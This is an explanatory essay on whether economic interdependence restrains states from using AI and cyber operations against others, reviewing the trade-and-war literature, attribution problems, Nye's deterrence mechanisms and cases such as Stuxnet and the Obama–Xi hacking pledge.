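# Economic interdependence as a restraint on state misuse of advanced AI

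## What economic interdependence is and how it might restrain a state

States are economically interdependent when each would be worse off if trade, investment or finance between them stopped. Since Montesquieu and Kant, writers have argued that such ties make governments more careful with one another. A recent version of the argument holds that a state that depends on world markets should mostly refrain from using AI to sabotage a neighbour's power grid or rob foreign banks, because it has something to lose. A state that sanctions have already shut out of much of world trade and finance has little left to lose. North Korea is the usual example.

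This reasoning entered discussions of AI misuse through work on hacking. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who did not much fear "a state competitor like China doing catastrophic damage to infrastructure" but worried about lower-tier states with "nothing to lose". Nye calls the restraint entanglement, which covers any ties that mean a successful attack harms the attacker as well as the victim.

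AI misuse here means a state's use of AI for espionage, theft, disruption, destruction or covert influence against others. States did all of these things with computers before they had capable AI, so the record of hacking is relevant to whether economic interdependence might restrain AI misuse.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

A country's trade volume is a poor guide to how much it would lose if trade were cut off. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how fast a cut in ties hurts a state, from vulnerability, which is how much the cut still hurts after the state has found substitutes. A country that buys all its gas through one pipeline is very sensitive to a shutoff, but it is not very vulnerable if it can bring in shipped gas within a year. A country with a two-year stockpile of advanced chips and only one possible supplier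 is not very sensitive to a cutoff but is very vulnerable.

Dale Copeland, who wrote *Economic Interdependence and War*, illustrates economic dependence with a numerical example in his reply to reviewers in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. Two states each have an economy of 100 units before they trade with each other. Trade raises one state's economy to 110, and its industry specializes. If its partner later cuts off trade, its economy falls to 85 because it has let its other industries run down. Its dependence is therefore 25 units, the 10 it gained from trade plus the 15 it would cost to adjust. If the partner gained only 7 and would fall only to 95, the partner's dependence is 12, which gives the partner more leverage.

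Patrick Shea, a reviewer, objected that a state can rebuild its old industries and climb back to 100. Copeland answered that a recovery over five years means little if rivals have grown to 115 or 130. The 15 units lost to adjustment fade with time, but the 10 units of gain stay lost unless the state finds new partners. A government that looks two years ahead therefore sees a much bigger penalty than one that looks ten years ahead.

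Governments exploit this dependence through sanctions and export controls. Sanctions restrict trade, finance or travel to punish another state or change its conduct. Export controls ban the sale of particular goods or technology abroad, or require a license for it, and they can apply before a state has done anything wrong.

### The kinds of operation

A cyber operation is a state's use of computer networks to spy, steal, disrupt, destroy or influence. Espionage copies information and leaves the systems running, and according to Nye, most serious intrusions are espionage. Theft takes money or something the thief can sell. Disruption stops a service for a while, as when malware cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers for three to six hours in December 2015. Destruction ruins equipment, as when the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked more than 1,000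 Iranian centrifuges. In 2012, an attack that many blamed on Iran ruined some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Influence operations try to sway opinion or politics, and the best-known case is the leak of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 American election campaign.

Spying and sabotage can be hard to distinguish, because code planted in a network to spy can sometimes be used later for sabotage, and a defender who finds it may not be able to tell which the intruder intended. The difference still matters a great deal for restraint, because economic ties give a state far more reason to avoid sabotaging a foreign bank than to avoid spying on it.

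### How ties could hold a state back

The simplest mechanism is that damage spreads back to the attacker through shared systems. A state that crippled the American power grid would hurt its own exporters' customers and the government whose bonds it holds. This would happen even if nobody identified the attacker. Malware can also spread further than its makers intended. Stuxnet infected computers all over the world, although it was built to do harm only at one Iranian plant. Espionage causes almost no such damage.

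Punishment, by contrast, depends on other people acting. Victims and their partners must work out who was responsible (attribution), then close their markets to that state, freeze its assets or stop selling to it. If the state sells a lot abroad, they have more trade to cut off.

Copeland argues that a government's trade expectations, meaning its forecast of future access to markets and supplies, restrain it, not its current trade. A state that trades heavily today may still conclude that its partners intend to cut it off whatever it does, and then good behaviour would not protect its trade. Copeland developed this theory to explain wars between great powers, but it also applies directly to covert operations.

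The remaining channel is domestic business. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of Copeland's reviewers, points out that the gains from trade go mainly to the firms that do the trading, so trade can restrain a state this way only if those firms' interest reaches the people who decide. It may reach them through lobbying, or through the effect of trade on tax revenue and military strength. Business can also push toward conflict, since companies that compete with imports may welcome a quarrel. Copeland concludes from what leaders said in the documents that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions for war. Fordham answers that politics also affects who becomes a leader. Japanese officials in 1941 may not have discussed domestic pressure, but assassinations had helped to decide which officials were in power. An intelligence service planning a secret operation is further from the exporters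 than a cabinet debating war, so this channel is probably weaker for hacking than for war.

Investors can act faster than lobbyists, and they don't need a government order to do so. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that capital reacts to political violence more sharply than trade does, because investors fear for assets they cannot easily move and pull out those they can. But investors can react only to dangers they know about, so a secret theft of files gives them little to react to.

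### The calculation

These mechanisms fit into one line. A state goes ahead with an operation when

B > D + p × q × S

B is what the state expects to gain, and D is the damage that would come back to it even if no one else acted. p is the chance that others identify the state as responsible, and q is the chance that its partners then act. S is the value to the state of what they would withhold, including expected future trade. S also reflects business pressure at home, which affects how much of the loss the leaders themselves feel.

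The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the parts interact.

| Case | B | D | p | q | S | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading state that expects its partners to do little | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 9 | Goes ahead |
| Trading state that expects a response more often | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 25 | Holds back |
| Sanctioned outsider | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 3.6 | Goes ahead |

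The two trading states have the same trade, gain from attacking and risk of discovery, and differ only in what they expect their partners to do. With these numbers, trade restrains a state once q exceeds about 0.11. Even a modest chance of a response is therefore enough, but trade does not restrain a state that expects no response.

Even if discovery and punishment were both certain, the outsider would lose 5 and gain 10, so better detection or a firmer resolve to punish would not change its decision. A lower B, through better defences at the target, could change it. So could a larger S, which would mean letting the outsider have something to lose.

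*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) reaches much the same result with a formal game. An attacker chooses whether to strike, and the victim then chooses whether to blame it. An attacker that is not vulnerable to blame should always attack. A vulnerable attacker facing a victim that is otherwise too unsure to blame anyone should hold back only when the loss from blame, times the chance that the victim knows enough to blame it, exceeds the gain. This is the calculation above without D and with p and q combined into a single number. Keeping p and q separate allows for a victim that knows who attacked it but does nothing.

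### Where the numbers come from

All of these quantities are hard to observe, and p and q are the attacker's beliefs. Nye stresses that attribution is a matter of degree. The attacker knows what it did but not how good the victim's forensics and intelligence are, so it may overestimate the victim's evidence and be deterred, or underestimate it and act recklessly.

Attackers also work to lower p. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers, with a penalty that deters only in proportion to the chance of correct attribution. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more. The paper's example is the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which Russian military intelligence attacked through North Korean internet addresses, according to American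 officials.

This is a problem for the claim about trade, because a noisy outsider makes it easier for better-connected states to hide. If the trading state in the second row of the table put its chance of discovery at 0.2 instead of 0.8, its expected cost would drop from 25 to 7 and it would go ahead, even though its trade had not changed.

A large S tends to come with a small q because both sides lose when ties break, so partners who punish a large trading state would also hurt themselves. Edwards and colleagues give the case of China's halt to exports of rare earths, which Japanese electronics makers needed, during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan had no good reply, and an accusation it could not back up would have made it look weak. It therefore did not directly accuse China, and the trade ended up restraining Japan rather than China.

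*The Closing Window* (2026) finds that an international agreement to limit AI development would also depend on p and q, because states must believe that others will detect violations and respond, and leaders may be unwilling to follow through. It adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. This reasoning is hard to extend to ordinary misuse. A government that has lost some files to a foreign intelligence service is annoyed rather than frightened, and it must still consider how a response would affect its exporters.

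A state's expectations about future trade change S. Suppose the trading state in the second row believes there is a 70 percent chance that its partners will cut it off within a few years whatever it does. In expectation, only 30 units of its trade then depend on its conduct, so the expected cost falls to 8.2 and the state goes ahead. Its trade figures for the current year would look normal.

S now includes access to AI itself. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. Nearly everyone else rents these models over the internet, and a supplier can end a rental. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted conditions of this sort in a partnership with the United States. The threat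 of losing access is real for a middle-sized economy but much weaker against China or the United States. It does not apply to copies of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

### An objection to the whole calculation

The formula treats B as fixed, and Gartzke and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. In their illustration, two states compete over 100 dollars. Fighting costs each of them 20, and each has an even chance of winning everything, so a fight is worth 30 to each side and both prefer any split that gives them more than 30 each. If fighting also costs each side 10 dollars in lost trade, a fight is worth only 20, and there are more splits that both prefer to fighting. But such splits existed before the trade was added. States fight because neither knows how little the other would accept, and both have reason to bluff. A rival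 that sees how much trade the other side has to lose can demand more.

For AI operations, this means that a trading state may come under more pressure because it trades, and may then find a covert operation more attractive than it otherwise would. Gartzke and colleagues still think that economic ties promote peace, because a government can show that it is serious by damaging a valuable relationship, and accepting some loss itself, instead of using force. They also allow that the fear of losing trade and capital may sometimes deter minor contests. Most cyber operations are minor by the standards of war, so this concession applies to many of the cases here, and the calculation is still useful as a rough guide.

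### What would count against the claim

Attacks by trading states would count against the idea that interdependence restrains states, and so would restraint by outsiders. If a trading state is caught spying, that is weak evidence, because D and q are close to zero for espionage and the calculation leads one to expect it. If it destroys a foreign company's systems, that is much stronger evidence. An outsider may be quiet because it lacks skilled people rather than by choice. The record also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. For over a year, the Iranians blamed the failures that Stuxnet caused on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.

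No evidence can count against the claim if its defenders can say after each attack that the attacker must have expected no punishment. To rule that out, researchers must either estimate q beforehand, from how partners responded to earlier operations, or follow a single state as its ties change. If governments cut off trade with a state and its operations grow no more destructive, the threat of losing trade was probably not what had restrained it.

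## Whether trade prevents war, 1909 to 2026

The claim that trade restrains hacking descends from an older claim that trade prevents war. Researchers have debated the older claim for more than a century and have much better data on it. Most recent evidence suggests that trade between two countries makes fighting between them somewhat less likely. Researchers still disagree about why, and about when dependence makes fighting more likely.

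### Angell and the First World War

In 1909 the British journalist Norman Angell published the pamphlet that grew into *The Great Illusion*. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes him as arguing that economic interdependence had made conflict between great powers too costly to pursue. Angell claimed that conquest does not pay, which left war possible because governments often do things that do not pay. Many people nonetheless remember him as having declared war impossible shortly before the First World War.

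The First World War refuted the hope that governments would see the costs of war and stay out. It did not show that the winners came out ahead or that trade had no effect. If trade had halved the risk of a great war from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, the chance of at least one such war over thirty years would have dropped from about 45 percent to about 26 percent, which is still a substantial risk.

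The longer record is no clearer. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) plots world trade against armed conflicts from 1870 to 2001. Before 1914, trade grew and conflicts were frequent. Between the world wars, both collapsed. After 1945, trade grew quickly and conflicts became less common, but they did not clearly decline further during the trade boom of the 1990s. Too much else changed over those years for the plot to settle whether trade prevents war.

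### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) shifted attention from how much two states trade to which of them needs the trade more. If one state needs it much more than the other does, the other can demand concessions by threatening to stop trading.

For realists, who think states care above all about their own security, interdependence is "just another word for vulnerability", in the words of a review essay on Copeland's book, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. A vulnerable state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. In the roundtable on Copeland's book by McAllister and colleagues, Fordham cites James Morrow's point that the less dependent state can also press for concessions until the dispute turns military.

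Trade gives a state something to lose, but its partner can also threaten the trade that makes up S, the loss a misbehaving state risks. If the partner often does so over matters unrelated to the state's conduct, the state's trade expectations fall. Krugman's *Trade, Peace and War* (2026) contrasts the belief of Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, that commerce promotes peace with today's weaponized interdependence, the use of control over hubs in economic networks to coerce or watch others.

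### Counting disputes

Wars between states are hard to study statistically because they are rare. States have fought fewer than 100 since 1815, by the usual definition of at least 1,000 battle deaths. Most researchers therefore study militarized interstate disputes, which also include threats, displays of force and smaller uses of force. Moving troops to a border or imposing a blockade can count. The usual unit of analysis is the dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one year.

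In 1996 the *Journal of Peace Research* printed two studies with opposite answers back to back. Oneal, Oneal and colleagues (1996), in *The Liberal Peace*, covered 1950 to 1985 and found that pairs of countries with economically important trade had fewer disputes. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, covered 14,341 dyad-years from 1870 to 1938, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. After controlling for shared borders, democracy, relative strength and alliances, the study found that low to moderate interdependence made disputes less likely and extensive interdependence made them more likely. It found no influence on wars, but with only 14 of them a real effect would have been hard to detect.

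Oneal and Russett's 1997 study, which also found a pacifying effect, shows where much of the disagreement comes from. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, trace the difference mainly to how each side measured interdependence. Oneal and Russett divided the trade between two countries by the size of each economy and used the lower of the two figures. Barbieri instead began with each country's trade with its partner as a share of all its foreign trade. Barbieri's score for a pair is

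interdependence = √(share₁ × share₂) × (1 − |share₁ − share₂|)

The first part is high when each state is an important trading partner for the other, and the second is high when the two states are about equally important to each other. Two invented pairs, each made up of identical countries, show how much the measures can differ.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's foreign trade, as a share of its economy | 4% | 60% |
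| Share of that trade that is with the partner | 50% | 10% |
| Trade with the partner, as a share of the economy (Oneal and Russett) | 2% | 6% |
| Barbieri's score | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Pair A is five times as interdependent as Pair B by Barbieri's measure, but Pair B is three times as interdependent as Pair A by Oneal and Russett's. Oneal and Russett's measure is closer to S, because a state that barely trades loses little when its main partner cuts it off. However, only Barbieri's measure reflects how hard it might be to replace the partner.

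The two sides also studied different periods, but that probably isn't the main explanation. *The Kantian Peace* (1999) extended Oneal and Russett's analysis to cover 1885 to 1992 and found that trade reduced disputes before the Cold War too. Its early data were patchy, with trade figures for only 61 percent of country pairs between 1885 and 1938, leaving out the years around the First World War, and it dropped all but the first year of each world war. Martin and colleagues add that Barbieri did not control for distance. Nearby countries both trade more and quarrel more, so leaving distance out can make trade look dangerous. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal 1999) replied to the critics by rerunning their models on data for 1950 to 1992, and maintained that trade still reduces conflict.

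Barbieri later found, in work with Jack Levy, that states often keep trading with their enemies during a war. This is a more awkward problem for the liberal side, because the fear of losing trade cannot restrain anyone if trade survives war. Martin and colleagues tested this and found that trade between two states fell by about 20 percent in a year of armed conflict, or by 38 percent in a model that measures each country's imports against its imports from the United States. Trade stayed lower for at least ten years. Other researchers have found both smaller and larger losses. War does seem to reduce trade, but by much less than 100 percent.

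### Capital and signals

Gartzke and colleagues accepted that economic ties and peace go together, but they attributed this to the signals states can send by damaging those ties, not to the fear of losing them.

One historical example is the Agadir crisis of 1911. In June France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, and Germany demanded compensation. Talks broke down in July and war looked close. French and British investors and banks began pulling money out of German banks, and by September Germany faced a financial crisis that threatened its currency. Germany gave way in November and recognised Morocco as a French protectorate. During the Suez crisis of 1956, British and French forces attacked Egypt on 31 October to retake the canal. The United States began selling pounds on 5 November and told Britain that it would block access to the International Monetary Fund's reserves. Britain ordered a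 ceasefire on 6 November.

Both cases also fit Hirschman's account, perhaps better. Germany and Britain gave in because other states could hurt them financially, and it is hard to separate what they learned about their opponents' resolve from what they feared losing. Agadir also shows that one success does not ensure lasting restraint, since France, Britain and Germany were at war three years later.

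The statistical part of the study covers 1951 to 1985 and includes only neighbouring states and pairs with a major power. Gartzke and colleagues measured how few restrictions each government placed on payments and capital, and how much foreign direct investment (such as foreign-owned factories) flowed in and out relative to the size of the economy. For a typical pair of neighbours, the chance that a dispute would begin in a given year was 1.05 percent. It was 0.28 percent when both capital measures were one standard deviation higher. The model held trade constant, so this effect of capital is separate from that of trade.

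Because investment data were sparse, this estimate rests on only 2,133 of 20,990 dyad-years. Countries that publish good investment statistics may be more peaceful for other reasons. The data also do not record signals directly. Gartzke and colleagues infer signalling from the drop in disputes, arguing that fear of losing trade should not cause a drop. If that theory is wrong, the drop could instead reflect ordinary deterrence.

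### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues separated trade with a potential enemy from trade with the rest of the world. In their model two states have a dispute and bargain over it, and each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war. The more both stand to lose, the more they concede and the less often talks fail. A slightly simplified version is

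chance of escalation = 1 − (L / V)²

L = σλ/(σ − 1) + τ₁m − (λ/(σ − 1) − τ₂)M

L is the loss from war and V is how uncertain each side is about the other. λ is the share of productive capacity each side would lose in the fighting, and σ is how easily goods from one country replace goods from another. τ₁ is how much war raises the cost of trading with the enemy, and τ₂ is how much it raises the cost of trading with everyone else. m is a country's imports from the rival as a share of its income, and M is the same share for its imports from everyone else.

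The invented figures below use λ = 0.1, σ = 6, τ₁ = 0.3 and V = 0.2.

| Imports from the rival (m) | Imports from everyone else (M) | Rise in the cost of trading with everyone else (τ₂) | Chance that a dispute escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | none | 57% |
| 10% | 20% | none | 47% |
| 5% | 60% | none | 62% |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 16% |

Trade with a rival makes escalation less likely, while trade with other countries makes it more likely, because a country with many other suppliers can do without one. But if war makes trade with third countries even moderately more expensive, as in the last row, that trade becomes a strong reason to avoid fighting.

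Martin and colleagues found that between 1950 and 2000 a conflict between two states had little or no effect on their trade with others, so the third row is closer to how the world worked. They estimated that thirty years of globalization had raised the risk of conflict by about 20 percent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart and had hardly changed it for countries further apart. Their model also predicts that globalization makes a world war less likely, because two blocs that contain every country have no outside suppliers.

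For misuse short of war, the equivalent of τ₂ is whether third countries join in the punishment. A state that trades with a hundred countries would lose little if only the victim retaliated, but a great deal if a coalition did.

However, research by Lee and Pyun, published by the Cato Institute in 2016, found that both bilateral trade and worldwide openness promote peace, the latter mainly between distant countries. Morelli and Sonno divided a pair's trade with each other by their trade with the whole world, and found that a higher ratio went with fewer disputes. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) applies a similar model to the current effort to cut trade with rivals. A country that depends less on its rival has to concede less to keep the peace, but both sides then have weaker reasons for restraint, so disputes may escalate more often.

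### Copeland's theory and Japan in 1941

Copeland's trade expectations theory is meant to explain why economic dependence sometimes leads to peace and sometimes to war. In this theory, a dependent state that expects to lose its trade may fight while it still can.

Copeland's dependent state has an economy of 110 with trade and 85 after a cutoff. If the state puts the chance of a cutoff at c, the expected value of peace is 110 − 25c. If fighting for its own supplies is worth 95, the state prefers war once c exceeds 0.6. A state that had never traded would still have an economy of 100 and would not fight. The trading state is dangerous because specialization leaves it worse off after a cutoff than if it had never traded.

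Japan in 1941 is Copeland's main case. It was bogged down in a war in China and depended on American oil. In July 1941 it occupied southern Indochina, which put Malaya, Singapore and the oil of the Dutch East Indies within reach of its forces. The Roosevelt administration responded with an embargo that cut off 80 percent of the oil Japan needed, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China. Copeland writes that Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved definitively toward war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent.

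Japan's leaders knew the odds were bad. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and Admiral Yamamoto had warned against starting a war with so little chance of success. But the leaders believed time was working against them, and they hoped a long fight across the Pacific islands would wear the Americans down. Record concludes that the embargo "provoked rather than cowed Japan", and that the attack on Pearl Harbor was essentially a raid to protect the conquest of Southeast Asia.

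Shea objects to this account by asking why Japan did not attack before the embargo, if expectations are what count. Copeland answers that Japan's expectations were good until world trade collapsed after 1929, and that great powers usually try diplomacy before they fight. Shea also notes that the embargo partly worked, since Japan became more cautious toward the Soviet Union and returned to negotiations. Copeland agrees that Japan would have attacked either the Soviet Union or the United States, and argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo in place to protect the Soviet Union, which was fighting Hitler. Record gives more weight to pride, since the American terms amounted to giving up an empire. Lehmann (2009) sees the embargo as a purposeful step in an American policy that had helped to create Japan's oil dependence.

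Copeland's wider evidence is weaker still because nearly all the cases ended in a crisis or a war. The book examines 40 cases among great powers from 1790 to 1991, and economic interdependence mattered in 30 of them. Copeland finds that trade expectations theory is consistent with about 87 percent of those 30, realism with roughly a third, and the liberal view with roughly a tenth. Fordham points out that the book leaves out relations between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 quarrel over Venezuela's border, which stayed peaceful. If trade kept the peace there, Copeland's method could not detect it. Morelli and Sonno make the same objection, so the liberal view's low score is little evidence against it.

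The theory's main insight survives this. It also supports Fordham's point that Copeland improved the liberal argument by replacing today's trade with the trade a state expects to have. For anyone hoping to use trade as a restraint, the lesson of 1941 is that the terms matter. A threat to cut trade can restrain a state that believes it can avoid the cut through concessions it is willing to make. Once trade has been cut and the government will never accept the terms for restoring it, trade no longer gives it a reason to behave.

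### Cheaper flights as a natural experiment

All of the statistical studies so far have difficulty isolating the effect of trade on war. War reduces trade, so a negative correlation between them may only show that enemies stop trading. Friendly countries also tend to trade more and fight less, whether or not trade causes the peace. To isolate the effect of trade, researchers need something that changes trade for reasons unrelated to politics.

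Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, used the falling cost of air transport to study whether trade prevents war, with data on countries around the world from 1962 to 2014. Long-range jets and dedicated freighters cut the cost of air freight from the 1960s, with faster declines in the 1980s. This helped some pairs of countries far more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq must travel about 14,000 kilometres through the Suez Canal, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper air freight changed little for them.

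The method first estimates how much extra trade each pair gained because of this difference between its air and sea routes, then tests whether the pairs that gained more fought less. The technology spread worldwide and geography fixed the routes, so the extra trade should not reflect how well two governments got along. According to a CSIS article co-written by one of the study's four economists, doubling trade in this way lowered the probability of militarized conflict between two countries by roughly 30 percent. When conflicts occurred, they were less intense, and governments were less likely to see each other as rivals.

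Feng and colleagues repeated the test using the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which abruptly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and the results supported those of the first test.

A 30 percent reduction is large, but the underlying risk is small. In Martin and colleagues' data for 1950 to 2000, about 4.5 of every 1,000 pairs of countries were in conflict in an average year. The reduction would bring that down to about 3.

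This is the best evidence so far that trade itself reduces fighting, but it may overstate the effect. Planes also carry business travellers, students and diplomats, who may make peace more likely independently of the goods traded. The estimate is also an average over many pairs of countries, most of which had little reason to fight, and it may not hold for two hostile great powers. *International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2020) had already used the falling cost of air transport, along with China's rise, to study whether countries move politically toward the partners they depend on.

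### Which goods and which governments

The kinds of goods two countries trade also matter. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, examines why tension between the United States and China rose even though their trade grew more than 100-fold between 1980 and 2010, giving each far more to lose from a conflict. Zeng argues that trade also makes states richer and stronger. A government that expects economic disruption to be temporary may accept some short-term loss for a lasting political or territorial gain.

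The pacifying effect of trade depends on how well each state can turn its trade gains into military power, which Zeng measures from the network of trade in strategic goods. Unless the gap in power between two states is extreme, the effect fades as the weaker one gets better at converting its gains. Selling a rival advanced AI chips gives it more to lose from a conflict but also more ability to attack, because the same chips can run a bank's software or a hacking campaign.

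Ito's *Trade and War, Revisited* finds that trade is linked to peace between democracies, but that the link is weak or almost absent when one of the two states is authoritarian. This is a serious problem for the claim that trade restrains AI misuse, because North Korea, Russia, China and Iran are all authoritarian. Feng and colleagues, however, found the largest reductions in conflict in East and Southeast Asia, with China and Myanmar among the countries where it fell most. The two studies use different methods, and neither result is firm enough to rule out the other. A cautious reading is that trade can reduce the risk of war with authoritarian states, but less reliably than among democracies.

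### From war to covert operations

None of these studies measured hacking. The standard data on militarized disputes leave out covert operations, as Oneal and Russett point out in a footnote. A year in which two states spied on each other constantly and sabotaged each other's networks could appear in the data as a year of peace.

War also threatens trade directly, while a covert operation usually does not. Fighting closes borders and wrecks ports, so the loss of trade follows largely without any decision by third parties. Everyone also knows who is fighting, so p in the previous section's calculation (the chance that others identify the attacker) is close to 1. For a hack, p may be well below 1, and q, the chance that anyone then responds by cutting trade, may be very low.

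*Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) separates hostile acts between governments by type. Armed conflict and hostility over trade itself both greatly reduced trade. Hostility in routine diplomacy, which made up most of the hostility measured, had no effect on trade. If a victim responds to a hack with only a diplomatic protest, the attacker's exports will probably be unaffected.

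The signalling argument applies even less well, because a secret operation proves nothing to a rival that does not know about it or cannot tell who did it.

Trade may even push states toward covert methods. Gartzke and colleagues cite earlier work by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, which found that liberal pairs of states had fewer militarized conflicts than other pairs but more conflicts of other kinds. States with close ties still quarrel, and when fighting would be too damaging, they pursue their disputes in less damaging ways. If hacking is one of those ways, trade could lower the risk of war between two states while hacking between them stayed the same or increased.

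## The argument applied to cyber operations, 2009 to 2018

Talk of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" began in the 1990s. Hacking was not on the US director of national intelligence's list of major threats in 2007, but by 2015 it was at the top. Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, warned in 2012 that attackers could shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. No state had done so, and analysts wanted to know why.

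Many arguments about deterring cyberattacks started from nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of massive retaliation prevents an attack. That model fits hacking badly, because a victim may need months to identify the attacker. In 2010 William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, said deterrence would rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation.

Economic ties offered another explanation. Nye took Hayden's worry about lower-tier states with "nothing to lose" from an October 2015 *New York Times* article. It was one official's opinion and did not mention trade. In his own article, published in the winter of 2016–17, Nye worked out how trade might explain the difference between such states and others.

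### Nye's four mechanisms

Nye uses "deterrence" for anything that persuades a state that an act will do it more harm than good, including but not limited to the threat of retaliation. He describes four ways to deter a state.

| Mechanism | What restrains the attacker | Must the victim know who did it? | Whom Nye expects it to restrain | Which acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fear of retaliation | Yes | States and others | Major uses of force; sanctions can answer lesser acts |
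| Denial | The attack looks futile or too expensive | No | Small states and criminals, but not the best intelligence services | Some crime and hacking |
| Entanglement | The attack also hurts the attacker | No | Major states such as China, less so North Korea | Major uses of force and major acts short of force |
| Norms | Loss of reputation | To some degree | Major states, less so rogue states | Attacks on civilians; cybercrime |

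States can punish a cyber operation by means outside computer networks, including trade sanctions. Nye cites Martin Libicki, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who ranked possible responses by how belligerent they are, from diplomatic protest through economic, cyber and physical force to nuclear weapons.

Denial means better defences and faster recovery. It uses up an attacker's time and money, but a major intelligence service that keeps trying will get into most networks.

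Nye thinks governments should agree not to attack certain targets, such as power grids in peacetime, instead of trying to ban cyber weapons. A weapon can differ from a harmless program by a single line of code, and inspectors could never confirm that a state had destroyed its stock. A United Nations group of government experts took the same approach in July 2015, and G20 leaders endorsed its report.

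Entanglement can restrain a state even if no one attributes the attack or retaliates. In the calculation B > D + p × q × S, entanglement is D and the threat of sanctions is p × q × S. People who say that trade restrains hackers often mean both. The distinction matters because trade makes sanctions more painful but does not make anyone impose them.

### Dollars and power grids

Nye's main example of entanglement is financial and does not involve hacking. In 2009 the Chinese military wanted to retaliate for American arms sales to Taiwan, and it pressed the government to sell part of its huge dollar reserves. The central bank objected that this would do serious harm to China's own finances, and the government sided with the bank.

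The example illustrates D well, since a large sale would have pushed down the value of the dollars China still held. It is weaker evidence about cyber operations, because China owned the dollars and so the harm to it was direct and easy to foresee. Nye's account of the episode comes from his earlier book and does not show how close the government came to selling.

Nye then imagines a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid, which would also hurt China's economy. He adds that the Communist Party's legitimacy depends heavily on China's growth, which depends more and more on the internet. China therefore has a reason to avoid disrupting the internet that is separate from its trade with the United States.

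The harm to the attacker's own economy depends heavily on the size of the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of any damage to the American economy reaches China. A blackout that cost the United States 200 billion dollars would then cost China 10 billion. An attack that cost one American company 100 million dollars would cost China 5 million, too little for any government to notice. Nye accepts that precise attacks on minor targets might do little harm to the attacker unless someone retaliates.

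Nye makes an exception for North Korea, whose ties to the world economy are so thin that entanglement "might not create significant costs" for it. He concludes that deterrence depends on the method used, who is being deterred, and what they are being deterred from doing. He also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else".

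Parts of the same government may also disagree about an attack. Nye suggests that some Chinese military hackers see the consequences differently from officials who manage the economy, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may differ about acceptable risk. Trade can restrain a state only if people who worry about trade have some control over its hackers.

The absence of a major attack on the American grid fits Nye's argument but is only weak support for it. Nye lists other reasons for restraint. Attackers can't be sure what their code will do in a complicated network, it may spread to third countries, and the victim may respond with military force. Russia traded much less with the United States than China did and did not black out American cities either, so something other than trade was probably enough to prevent such an attack. According to press reports that Nye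 cites, both countries had placed malicious code in the American grid since 2011, so they may have wanted the ability to attack in a war even if they did not want to in peacetime.

### The Obama–Xi pledge

Commercial hacking is a harder test, because stealing a company's designs does almost no damage to the thief's own economy. Nye wrote that deterring China from this kind of theft had proved more difficult than deterring an attack on the grid. Economic ties could restrain such theft only through the threat of sanctions.

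The United States said that it spied for political and military purposes but did not steal secrets to help its companies, a distinction China did not accept. American pressure on China grew over about two and a half years. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant publicly tied years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese military. According to *Hacking for ca$h*, a commentary in an Australian policy institute's publication, The Strategist, a high-level American commission estimated that year that intellectual property theft cost 300 billion dollars a year and blamed China for 50 to 80 percent of it. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, and China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues.

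In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people and organisations involved in serious hacking. By late August his administration was preparing "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen secrets, according to a *Washington Post* story quoted in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft* (Goldsmith, 2015). President Xi Jinping was due in Washington within weeks for his first state visit (Hackett, 2015, *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage*).

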